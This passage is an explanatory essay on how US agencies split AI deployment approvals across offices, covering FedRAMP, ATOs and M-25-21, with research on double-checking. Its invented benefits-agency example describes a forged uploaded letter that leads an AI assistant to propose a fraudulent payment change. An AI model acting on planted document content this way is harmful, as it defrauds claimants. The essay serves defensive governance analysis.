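# Fragmented approval of AI deployments and the whole-system risk that no one owns

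## The approvals an AI tool passes through and the risk between them

Before a government agency or a large company uses an AI tool, several of its offices have to approve it. The purchasing office approves the contract, the security office approves the system, the privacy office approves the handling of personal information, and lawyers and managers give their own approvals. Each of these is a *sign-off*, one office's formal approval of the part of a deployment it has to check. Agencies built most of this process for ordinary software and have since added checks for AI. More AI now goes through this process. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

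Critics of fragmented approval say that every office approves its piece and no one owns the risk of the whole. This is partly right, but how far depends on whether they mean that no one has been named as responsible for that risk, that the official responsible lacks the power to act on it, or that no one tested the system as a whole.

### The usual sequence in a US agency

Two of the six steps an AI tool usually goes through are *FedRAMP certification* and an *authorization to operate* (ATO). FedRAMP certification is the US government's reusable finding that a cloud service has met the requirements of FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program. An ATO is a senior agency official's decision to accept the security and privacy risk of running a particular information system. FedRAMP also called its finding an "authorization" until 2026, when it changed the word to avoid confusion with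 the ATO, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| Step in a US agency | Question the approver has to answer | Rough equivalent in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Can we buy this lawfully, at a fair price and on terms that protect us? | Vendor and contract review |
| FedRAMP certification | Does the vendor's cloud service meet the government's common security requirements? | An outside auditor's report on the vendor's security |
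| ATO | Will a senior official accept the security and privacy risk of running this information system? | Internal security approval |
| Privacy review | What personal information does the system handle, and what protects it? | Privacy or data protection assessment |
| AI impact classification | Does the AI's output weigh enough on people's rights or safety to require extra safeguards? | Risk rating by an AI committee |
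| Launch decision | Should staff start using this tool, for this purpose, now? | Go-live approval by the business unit |

The order of approvals is less fixed than it looks in a table. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that agencies and vendors have had trouble working out when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. Companies have more freedom than agencies to choose the order and who signs.

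OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes the approval process at one agency, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources policy for the federal government. An AI system there needs a security impact assessment and an ATO before deployment. If it processes sensitive or personal information, it also needs a privacy threshold assessment, which is a screening step, and a full privacy impact assessment where the rules require one. Staff write a separate AI impact assessment. A governance board reviews it and decides whether the project may advance from sandbox to development, then to pilot, and then to production.

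The AI-specific approval comes mainly from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually cited as M-25-21. The memorandum defines *high-impact AI* as uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. These uses must meet minimum risk practices such as testing before deployment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. A footnote adds that accepting risk for an AI use is "separate from, and does not supersede" the authorization of information systems. One tool can therefore need two acceptances of risk, and the memorandum does not require the same person to sign both.

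The two signatures also differ in scope. M-25-21 applies only to the functions of an information system that rely on AI. Its definition of AI risk excludes the privacy and security of the data that go into a model, which other federal rules cover. An ATO covers an information system's security and privacy, and the official who signs it does not have to decide whether the AI gives good advice about a person's claim.

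Federal purchasing rules also set terms for AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies so that contracts for large language models include specified requirements. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, followed with AI-specific contract language that took effect on October 19, 2026. Recent agency documents may also use "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current name for AI. The Social Security Administration uses the abbreviation on its website and still cites M-25-21 as the basis of its strategy.

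### Why agencies divide the work

There are good reasons to divide the approvals, the most obvious being expertise. A privacy lawyer is unlikely to notice a badly configured access key, and a security engineer may not know whether a letter to a claimant meets the legal requirements for notice. M-25-21 accordingly directs the larger agencies to include officials for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties on their AI governance boards. The board described in GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) has twenty listed members besides its chair and co-chair.

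Specialists also tend to avoid ruling on matters outside their expertise. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies which AI materials count as federal records, and states that it sets no policy on AI governance, privacy, security or ethical use. That is appropriate, since archivists should not decide network security policy. But an agency could follow the guidance fully and learn nothing about whether the tool is safe.

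Reviewers also need to be independent, because the team that built a tool, or badly wants it, is a poor judge of its faults. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires a review by someone within the agency who had no part in the development, and the reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk. Separation of duties, a related idea borrowed from accounting, means that no one person should be able to start, check and complete a transaction. If the same manager picked the vendor, vouched for its security and released the money, one mistake or bribe would be enough to get a faulty tool approved.

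The remaining reason is speed. Dozens of agencies may use the same cloud service, and each would waste time repeating the same technical assessment. FedRAMP asks them to reuse the existing assessment and focus on whether the service, as they plan to configure and connect it, is acceptable for their own mission.

Merging the sign-offs into one would lose these advantages, so any review of the whole system should add to the specialists' work rather than replace it. The obvious objection is that agencies already have plenty of approvals, and OMB has told them in its memo to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". A further review is worth adding only if it finds problems that the existing ones miss.

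### An invented example: the benefits agency

Take a government agency that pays benefits. The agency is invented, and so is everything that happens in it. It deploys an AI assistant for its caseworkers and connects the assistant to six systems:

- case files, which hold the history of each claim
- documents, meaning the forms, letters and evidence that claimants upload
- email between caseworkers and claimants
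- identity records, which confirm who a claimant is
- fraud flags, which a separate unit attaches to suspicious claims
- payments, where the amount and the bank account are set

The assistant summarizes files, drafts letters and proposes changes to payments. It cannot change a payment by itself. A caseworker reads each proposal and approves or rejects it. The vendor's cloud service holds a FedRAMP certification, the agency has issued an ATO, and the privacy, purchasing and AI offices have all signed off. Suppose too that each of them did careful work.

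According to MeriTalk, Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer of the Social Security Administration, said in June 2026 that agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks in other software as well as answering questions) was ready to support agency missions. He cautioned that success depends on governance, security and operational safeguards.

### Whole-system risk, interaction hazards and risk owners

*Whole-system risk* is the chance that an AI tool, together with the systems, data, people and procedures around it, causes harm. It includes ordinary failures, such as a model misreading a date. It also includes *interaction hazards*, which arise from how the parts work together and can cause harm even when each part works as approved.

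In the benefits agency, for example, someone uploads a forged letter in a claimant's name, giving a new bank account. The assistant, which has permission to read the letter, summarizes it accurately and proposes the matching change to the payment record. The caseworker sees that the proposal agrees with the summary and approves it. But both came from the forged letter, so the caseworker was checking that letter against itself. The security office had no reason to test for this, since no one broke into anything. The AI office could have measured the accuracy of the summaries and found it excellent.

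The term *risk owner* needs a stricter meaning than it often gets. The international standard vocabulary for risk management, as quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, defines the owner as a person or entity with "the accountability and authority to manage a risk". Here it means the person who answers for a risk and has the information, money and authority to reduce or refuse it. An official who never sees test results cannot judge the risk, and one without a budget cannot pay for a fix. If the official has no power to refuse, their signature only records that the launch happened. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners*, which is training material for corporate risk managers, similarly recommends a single owner for each risk, a manager or executive who can provide the budget and order the response.

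Federal rules create plenty of owners in a weaker sense. In its glossary, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, defines an *information owner* as the official with authority over specified information. The *authorizing official*, who signs the ATO, is defined there as the official who assumes responsibility for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk. The benefits agency could have six information owners, one for each connected system, along with an authorizing official and whoever signed for the AI use. All eight could do their jobs properly without any of them being answerable for the forged letter.

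### Three claims that people run together

"No one owns the risk" can mean that the agency has named no owner, that the owner it named lacks the means to manage the risk, or that no one has looked at the whole system. Appointing someone solves only the first problem. An official without staff also needs the budget to hire them, and even an official with a budget won't find a hazard if nobody tests the assembled system.

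Federal agencies often do have a named owner of the risk, in the literal sense. NIST's *Approval to Operate* defines an ATO as a senior official's explicit acceptance of risk, and a high-impact AI use needs a separate signature. At the Office of Personnel Management, the director chairs the AI governance board, which may suspend a non-compliant system's ATO and begin to retire the system. This gives the board power over a whole deployment, at least on paper, but the agency's plan gives no example of the board using it.

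The claim is stronger for tools that an agency has not classed as high-impact. In *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined two general-purpose chat tools that clinicians were using with patient information. VA had not classed either tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared them to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. The two offices coordinating VA's AI work in health care did so "without a formalized governance relationship". In effect, the individual clinicians who used the tools bore much of the risk.

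Owners who lack the means are harder to document because an organization chart does not show which owners those are. Langevin writes that some chief AI officers are career officials with dedicated staff, while others are acting or combine the role with unrelated duties and have limited support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts. If that is right, a procedure that relies on a human check may depend on someone who has no time to make it. In the Nextgov commentary *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, the attorney Arthur Sidney writes that a tool can pass legal and procurement review, yet it may be unclear who can suspend it if it later starts to go wrong. This testimony and opinion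 make the problem credible but do not establish how common it is.

The VA review is better evidence that no one has looked at the whole system. Inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA already treated Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated note-writing tool, as high-impact and applied safeguards to it, but staff were using the chat tools for similar work without those safeguards. VA's AI leaders had also deployed the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, whose AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the health system's digital office.

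The inspectors then searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, for any mention of AI and found none. The system could not have shown whether the tools were causing harm, because it had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI. The inspectors identified a risk but did not report that the tools had injured anyone.

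VA's response suggests that ordinary management can close at least some of this gap. After the inspector general issued an early warning in January 2026, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The health system's head later agreed to two of the inspector general's three recommendations and agreed in principle to the third, with April 2027 as the target for completing them.

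## Why several sound approvals do not add up to approval of the whole

VA closed part of its gap by giving the patient safety center a seat on a committee. A seat gives people a place to raise hazards they know about, but it helps less with interaction hazards because anyone who could raise them might not know they exist. Large organizations also split up knowledge and responsibility in ways that hide such hazards, even when every reviewer is competent and honest.

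### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that some accidents happen even though every part did what its designers intended. Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, such as a valve sticking, a backup pump not starting, and a tank overheating, which more reliable parts and spares could prevent. Leveson accepts that many accidents fit this picture. But Control, a trade magazine for process engineers, quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". She attributes this to the growing number of ways in which parts can affect one another, which software has made worse.

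An analyst using Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), lists the things a system must never do and works out what prevents each one. *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, quotes her description of safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". In the benefits agency, one rule might be that no money goes to a bank account the claimant has not confirmed. Every system that handles the forged letter works as intended, but none enforces that rule.

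NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost during its descent in December 1999, is a well-known example. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the sensors' signal shut down the descent engines. The legs could produce the same signal when they unfolded in the air, and the software had no step for discarding it. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down too early, but no flight data confirmed this and the board could not rule out other causes.

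The lander is an imperfect example of an accident without failures. Warwick reports on the aviation news site FlightGlobal that engineers ran a test with the touchdown sensors miswired and did not repeat it with the right wiring. The official report blamed inadequate software design and testing. The parts did combine badly, but a correct test of the assembled lander would probably have caught the problem.

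The sociologist Charles Perrow had already explained such accidents in general terms in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He singled out two properties of dangerous systems. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways neither designers nor operators expect. *Tight coupling* means one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He thought that a system with both properties would sooner or later have a serious accident however careful its staff were, and that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity.

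*Beyond Normal Accidents*, which draws on Leveson's work, is more hopeful. It concedes that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that they can prevent whole classes of accidents by removing hazards, simplifying the design and loosening the links between parts. The benefits agency has an advantage over a nuclear plant because a change of bank account can wait two days. In that time, a caseworker could phone the claimant on a number that was in the file before the letter arrived. This would stop the forged letter and many frauds that no one at the agency had thought of.

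### Twenty-one pairs

The agency's assistant and the six systems connected to it make seven systems. Each can pair with six others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs.

If the owner of each connected system approves the assistant's access to that system, each owner has covered one of the 21 pairs. The security office may check whether all six of the assistant's connections are encrypted and who can use them. That leaves fifteen pairs of systems that the agency already had, such as documents and payments. In many of these pairs, the only link used to be a caseworker who read one screen and typed into another. The assistant now carries information between them, but understandably no one listed them as new connections.

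The forged letter involves one of the fifteen pairs, documents and payments. Another pair is fraud flags and email. If the assistant reads a fraud flag and then drafts an email explaining why a claim is delayed, the agency may tip off the person it is investigating. The fraud unit approved access to the flags, and the email team approved the drafting. The privacy office might trace personal information through several of these pairs, but it would check whether the agency may lawfully use the information this way, and a lawful use can still result in a payment to a thief.

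The pair count is a rough guide, because many of the 21 pairs will be harmless and some hazards need three systems or more. The seven systems can form 120 groups of two or more, and adding an eighth would raise the number of pairs to 28 and the number of groups to 247. Hazard analysis is an established procedure for finding dangerous combinations. At half an hour per pair, one person could use it to check all 21 pairs in less than two working days, but in the agency as described this work is not part of anyone's job.

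### Many hands, and who knew what

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave one of the best-known explanations of why an organization full of capable people would leave that work undone. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it, which is known as the *problem of many hands*.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that individuals can still be responsible. He holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse an official who was negligent in not knowing. An executive can be responsible for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done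 the same, because it would excuse every official involved.

Thompson thinks the harm is often greater than the sum of the individual faults, even after an inquiry has blamed everyone who deserves it. He therefore proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the organization's structure and to correct its defects or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organization well, but he admits that these requirements conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with colleagues. He also thinks they need dedicated positions, because adding the duty to existing job descriptions is not enough.

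The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, writing about pollution and nuclear power in the 1980s, used the phrase *organized irresponsibility* to describe a society in which institutions produce serious dangers, but the legal and scientific rules for assigning blame hold none of them responsible. Ten factories may each stay within the legal emissions limit and together make a town ill. A court that requires proof of which factory harmed which resident will convict none of them. On Beck's account, the fault lies in the rules, and better compliance would not help because the factories already comply.

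The American sociologist Diane Vaughan focused more on what people knew. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor that made the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold, but the top officials who made the final decision did not hear of it. Vaughan used the term *structural secrecy* for the way specialization, layers of management and summarized paperwork keep people from understanding what others in the organization know, even when no one is hiding anything.

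Suppose that the forged letter succeeds and the benefits agency pays a thief. Based on Thompson, an investigator would expect to find several people who were each slightly at fault, and no one whose fault matches the loss. Based on Beck, the investigator would expect to find that every office had followed its rules and that the claimant could not show which office caused the loss. Vaughan's work suggests looking for someone who knew of the hazard. Perhaps a payments clerk had noticed a run of suspicious account changes, but the summary that reached the authorizing official listed only open security findings. The three accounts can all be true of one case, but they call for different repairs. Thompson's remedy is a named overseer, Beck's analysis points to new rules about who must prove what, and Vaughan's points to a better way to get the clerk's warning to the official. To find out which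 repair is needed, an approver can start by asking whether anyone in the agency already knew of the hazard.

### When the hands belong to different companies

An AI tool usually also depends on companies outside the agency. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide the supply chain into developers, who train a model; deployers, who adapt it for a particular use; users, who put it to work; and recipients, who experience the results. In the example, the developer would be a model company, the deployer the assistant's vendor, the user the agency, and the recipient the claimant.

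Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm can occur, and are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about flaws that others found earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

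They give three reasons why a user may miss a risk that its suppliers built in. A supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet, probably to protect commercial secrets. It may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and may not appear until the user puts the AI to work. The first reason goes beyond Vaughan's account, because a company that guards its trade secrets is withholding information on purpose. An agency could therefore reorganize its own offices perfectly and still lack the information it needs.

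Reed and colleagues also point out that an organization that monitors its AI closely can no longer plead ignorance and acquires a duty to intervene, so it may prefer not to monitor it. They would keep the user primarily responsible but have regulators recognize that suppliers share responsibility, according to what each contributed, knew and could control. Microsoft, which helped fund the research, would be one of the suppliers affected. Their legal analysis draws mainly on other scholars' work, so it gives good reasons to expect gaps but does not measure how often they occur.

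The same paper describes a case that counts against the bleakest reading of Beck. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that it had not broken the law because no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this, holding that an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Regulators can therefore hold an organization responsible even when an automated system produced the decision, but this does not settle who inside the organization should have prevented the harm.

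### What another signature is worth

How much several reviewers catch that one would miss depends on how independent they are. Suppose that three reviewers look for the same hazards and that each misses 20% of them. If they work independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that all three still sign, but half the time the later two rely on the first reviewer's finding. In those cases, 20% of hazards get through, as they would with a single reviewer. The overall share is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 10.4%, thirteen times as high.

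Reviewers will miss any hazard that is in no one's remit. Suppose a tenth of all hazards are like this, and three fully independent reviewers each miss a fifth of the rest. Then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 10.7% of hazards get through. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind would lower the figure only to 10.1%. These numbers are invented, and they probably understate how many hazards get through the usual approval process. Security, privacy and purchasing offices mostly look for different things, so a badly configured access key may get one expert review rather than three.

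Extra checkers can also change how everyone else behaves. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could leave the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons. In common-mode error, one fault defeats several safeguards at once, as when a guard is working for the attackers. In social shirking, people do less because others are on duty. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three.

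*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the benefit of adding guards depends on how their shirking is modelled. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are 76% effective, five are 56% effective and six are useless. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards are then about 92% effective, and the total declines only slowly after that. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which model was right, and that mock attacks could supply some. Both models assume that people slacken when others share their task, which psychologists have tested.

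### Experiments on double-checking

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes, with cross-checking an automatic system's decisions as one of their tasks. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while those who believed a partner was checking the same decisions averaged 85. Together, both partners' checks covered 125 decisions, which was not significantly better than one person alone. The automatic system made no errors during the session, so the experiment measured how much people checked rather than how many failures they caught.

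Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured how many failures people caught, in two experiments with a similar setup. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than individuals. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

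An experiment with a robot more closely resembles the caseworker's situation with the assistant. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) analyzed the work of 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and its marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session. The robot then missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups had searched about the same area for about the same time, so the researchers suggested that the second group was looking without really seeing. This was one small experiment, but if the effect is real, an agency could not detect it by timing its caseworkers or counting the files they open.

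The best field evidence comes from a children's hospital. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues report on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a "primed" check. Among doses that required double-checking, the practice was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

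When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. Nurses may pay more attention to checks they choose to make, but they may also have chosen different kinds of doses to check, and the study was observational, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well independence works. Other hospital research is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. An audit of public and private hospitals, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked.

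The clearest evidence for a second check comes from Cymek's own later work. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), people searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. There was no sign of reduced effort. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets and people working alone found 39.8%, so the pairs did slightly better than expected from two independent solo inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 against 1.6 for people working alone.

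In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner, and they spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did. But when the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the session, pairs still found 67% of the targets, about as many as in the first experiment. Cymek contrasts this with an earlier study in which people had other tasks to do at the same time. The second checkers in that study cut their effort considerably only if they could see the first checkers' results. Even then, the pairs caught more defects than people working alone.

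### From nurses and inspectors to approval offices

None of these people were officials approving software, so the findings apply only by analogy. Some differences suggest that officials would do better. Each official signs by name, and people slack off less when others can identify their contribution. Officials with different expertise are also less likely to feel they are repeating someone else's work.

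Other differences make things worse. A later office normally sees the earlier approvals in the file, which puts it in much the same position as a primed nurse. It also has other work to do, and second checkers cut their effort most when they did too. Officials rarely get the individual feedback that kept the monitoring pairs diligent, because harm may show up long after launch and may never be traceable to a particular sign-off. Software reviewers do sometimes rely on one another, as they did with a Microsoft cloud service described in the next section. Offices that all work from the vendor's description of its product will also share any mistake in it, which is a version of Sagan's common-mode error.

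It seems reasonable to treat a second sign-off on the same question as useful if the second reviewer examined the evidence separately, and as doubtful otherwise. An approver cannot tell from the signature alone whether the reviewer did so. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital research, makes a similar observation about medication records, where a documented double-check may not have been independent. An approver can ask the later reviewer what they examined themselves and what they took from the earlier file.

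Independent checks can still miss a danger that no one has been told to look for. The pairs in the mammogram experiment did well because both people were looking for the letter E. If the danger had been a different letter, two careful, independent inspectors could both have missed it. Similarly, no office in the benefits agency has been told to check the route from documents to payments. More independent work by the existing offices would not find that route unless one of them took on the job of checking it.

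## What a FedRAMP certification covers and what it leaves to the agency

The FedRAMP certification for the benefits agency's assistant covers the vendor's cloud service. It does not cover the route from documents to payments, which runs through systems the agency operates itself. FedRAMP is designed to divide responsibility this way, and the division works as long as the shared assessment is sound and agencies know what it leaves out.

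### From the 2011 program to the 2026 rules

Agencies used to vet cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal security requirements differently. In December 2011 the federal chief information officer set up FedRAMP to let agencies share one assessment of each service. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which placed it within GSA.

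In July 2024, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), usually cited as M-24-15, replaced the 2011 instructions and became the current policy. Shalanda Young, then the director of OMB, wanted the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public list of services, to grow from a few hundred entries to many thousands. She also wanted FedRAMP to have enough expertise to check providers' security claims, but the two aims compete for the same staff.

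FedRAMP responded with 20x, a faster route to certification that it announced in March 2025. Providers mainly document their security plans on the older route, called Rev5, whereas on 20x they mainly supply measured results for a set of Key Security Indicators, covering areas such as restricting network traffic and logging changes. In the first 20x pilot, FedRAMP received 26 submissions and initially authorized 12 at the lowest level. Across both routes, it completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog.

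On June 24, 2026, FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules, which cover both routes. The rules have applied to new 20x certifications since July 4 and become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

The switch from "authorization" to "certification" reached the Marketplace on May 4, 2026. The law still uses the older word, and both terms refer to the same status. FedRAMP also replaced its three impact levels with four classes:

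| Class | Former level | Independent assessment under FedRAMP's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new in 2026) | Optional, but the provider needs another accepted security audit from the past 12 months |
| B | Low | Every year |
| C | Moderate | Every year |
| D | High | Every year |

In FedRAMP's (2026) definitions, a class describes how much assurance the provider supplies, from minimal in Class A to significant in Class D. The old levels described something slightly different, how much harm a loss of the information could do. An agency still has to work out for itself how much harm a failure of its own system could do.

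### Who assesses the service, and who pays

The company that sells the service hires and pays the assessor. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers in Classes B to D to be assessed every year, either by a firm that FedRAMP recognizes or by FedRAMP itself. FedRAMP itself assesses only services it has decided to prioritize, which it calls "extremely rare".

Assessors have to check that a safeguard exists and that it works. If a provider's documents describe a firewall that blocks certain traffic, the assessor confirms that the provider has set up the firewall that way and that it blocks the traffic. The assessor has to examine the safeguard itself, including its code where appropriate, rather than rely only on documents and screenshots.

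Class A requires much less. FedRAMP (2026) accepts a recent audit under another framework, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The provider must also explain how it meets a short list of FedRAMP's own rules, but no FedRAMP-recognized assessor has to check the explanation.

The 2026 rules also reduced the assessor's influence on the result. When FedRAMP itself decides whether to grant a certification, assessors no longer recommend for or against it, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the provider, which must include them in its application without changing their meaning. When an agency sponsors a Rev5 service, the assessor usually still makes a recommendation to that agency. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the new approach to the 2022 law, under which FedRAMP is expected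 to make the assessment and may use outside firms to help.

Taking the recommendation away from a firm that the vendor pays helps only if FedRAMP's own staff have time to study the findings. According to a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, the program was down to about two dozen employees. Its annual budget was $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while it was approving services at a record pace.

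Providers pay the assessors who review them, just as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. FedRAMP lets assessors collaborate with a provider and offer advice, but they must keep enough distance to challenge its claims and report disagreements plainly. GSA told ProPublica that this payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. Still, an assessor that reports too many problems may lose a client.

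### Where the certification ends

The provider decides which parts of its business the assessment covers, but FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires it to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect whether those data stay confidential, correct and available. The provider must also document how information flows through the service.

Many cloud services depend on other companies' services. An AI vendor might send each question to a model that another company runs. If such a *third-party information resource* could affect federal data, the provider has to document how and why it uses the resource and what it does to limit the risk. According to FedRAMP's changelog (2026), each product's Marketplace page has listed these resources since November 2, 2026, and marked which have their own certification. An approver at the benefits agency could look up the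 assistant on the Marketplace in a few minutes.

The certification does not cover software that the provider delivers separately for agencies to install and run, which typically includes mobile apps and desktop programs. If caseworkers reached the assistant through such a program, the agency would have to do its own check of the program. Class A providers must identify what their service consists of, but the rules on documenting information flows and third-party resources apply only to Classes B to D.

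The forged letter would not have concerned a FedRAMP assessor. FedRAMP defines the practices it checks as measures that protect information resources, and those measures would all have worked here. The false information came in through the agency's own upload page and went out through its own payment system.

### What agencies must do and may not demand

FedRAMP warns agencies: "Do not simply ATO a cloud service offering itself!" An agency should instead authorize its own information system, which includes the cloud service. The authorizing official accepts the risk of the agency's use of the service, including the information it puts in, the settings it chooses and the integrations it enables. For the benefits agency, that risk includes the assistant's connections to all six systems.

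The law gives certified services a *presumption of adequacy*. Young explains that an agency issuing an ATO must presume that the security assessment in the provider's package is adequate, up to the impact level the assessment covers. The agency can set the presumption aside if there is a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements or if the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" for the purpose. Agency heads remain legally responsible for deciding what security their agency needs.

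In its rules on agency use, FedRAMP (2026) turns this policy into specific duties. "Must" marks a binding rule and "should" a recommendation.

| What the rule concerns | What agencies are told |
|---|---|
| Completing an ATO for the system that uses the service | Must |
| Reviewing the provider's security configuration guide and choosing the relevant settings | Must |
| Requiring more information from the provider than FedRAMP does | Must not, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP |
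| Insisting on a 20x or a Rev5 certification | Must not, with the same exception |
| Considering the third-party resources that the service uses | Should |
| Reading the provider's regular reports on changes to the service | Should |
| Authorizing a Class A service for more than 12 months | Should not, unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class |

Agencies must follow the limit on demanding information, but looking at third-party resources is only recommended. An official who never asked which company runs the model behind an AI assistant would have ignored a recommendation but broken no rule in this set. This seems backwards for AI, because a supplier may know about flaws that its customers cannot see, as Reed and colleagues pointed out.

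There is a reasonable case for both rules, though. If dozens of agencies each sent a provider their own security questionnaire, they would bring back the duplication that FedRAMP exists to remove. Providers in Classes B to D already have to document their important third-party resources, so an agency that wants to consider them only has to read the package. A small agency with hundreds of cloud services may sensibly read some packages more closely than others.

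The limit on demanding information still lets agencies ask general questions and seek clarification of what the provider has already supplied. The rule also does not stop an agency from testing its own assembled system, which is where the forged letter would show up. It is less clear whether an agency needs a finding of demonstrable need before it can require, say, the assistant's error rates on benefit letters. The rule's title refers to security requirements, but its text covers any "additional information or materials". An approver who expects to need such data should ask early who at the agency can make that finding.

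### AI services at the front of the queue

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the IT heads of federal agencies, urgently asked FedRAMP to put conversational AI services first. FedRAMP agreed within a week. To qualify, according to FedRAMP (2025), a service designed for routine use by federal workers has to meet five criteria:

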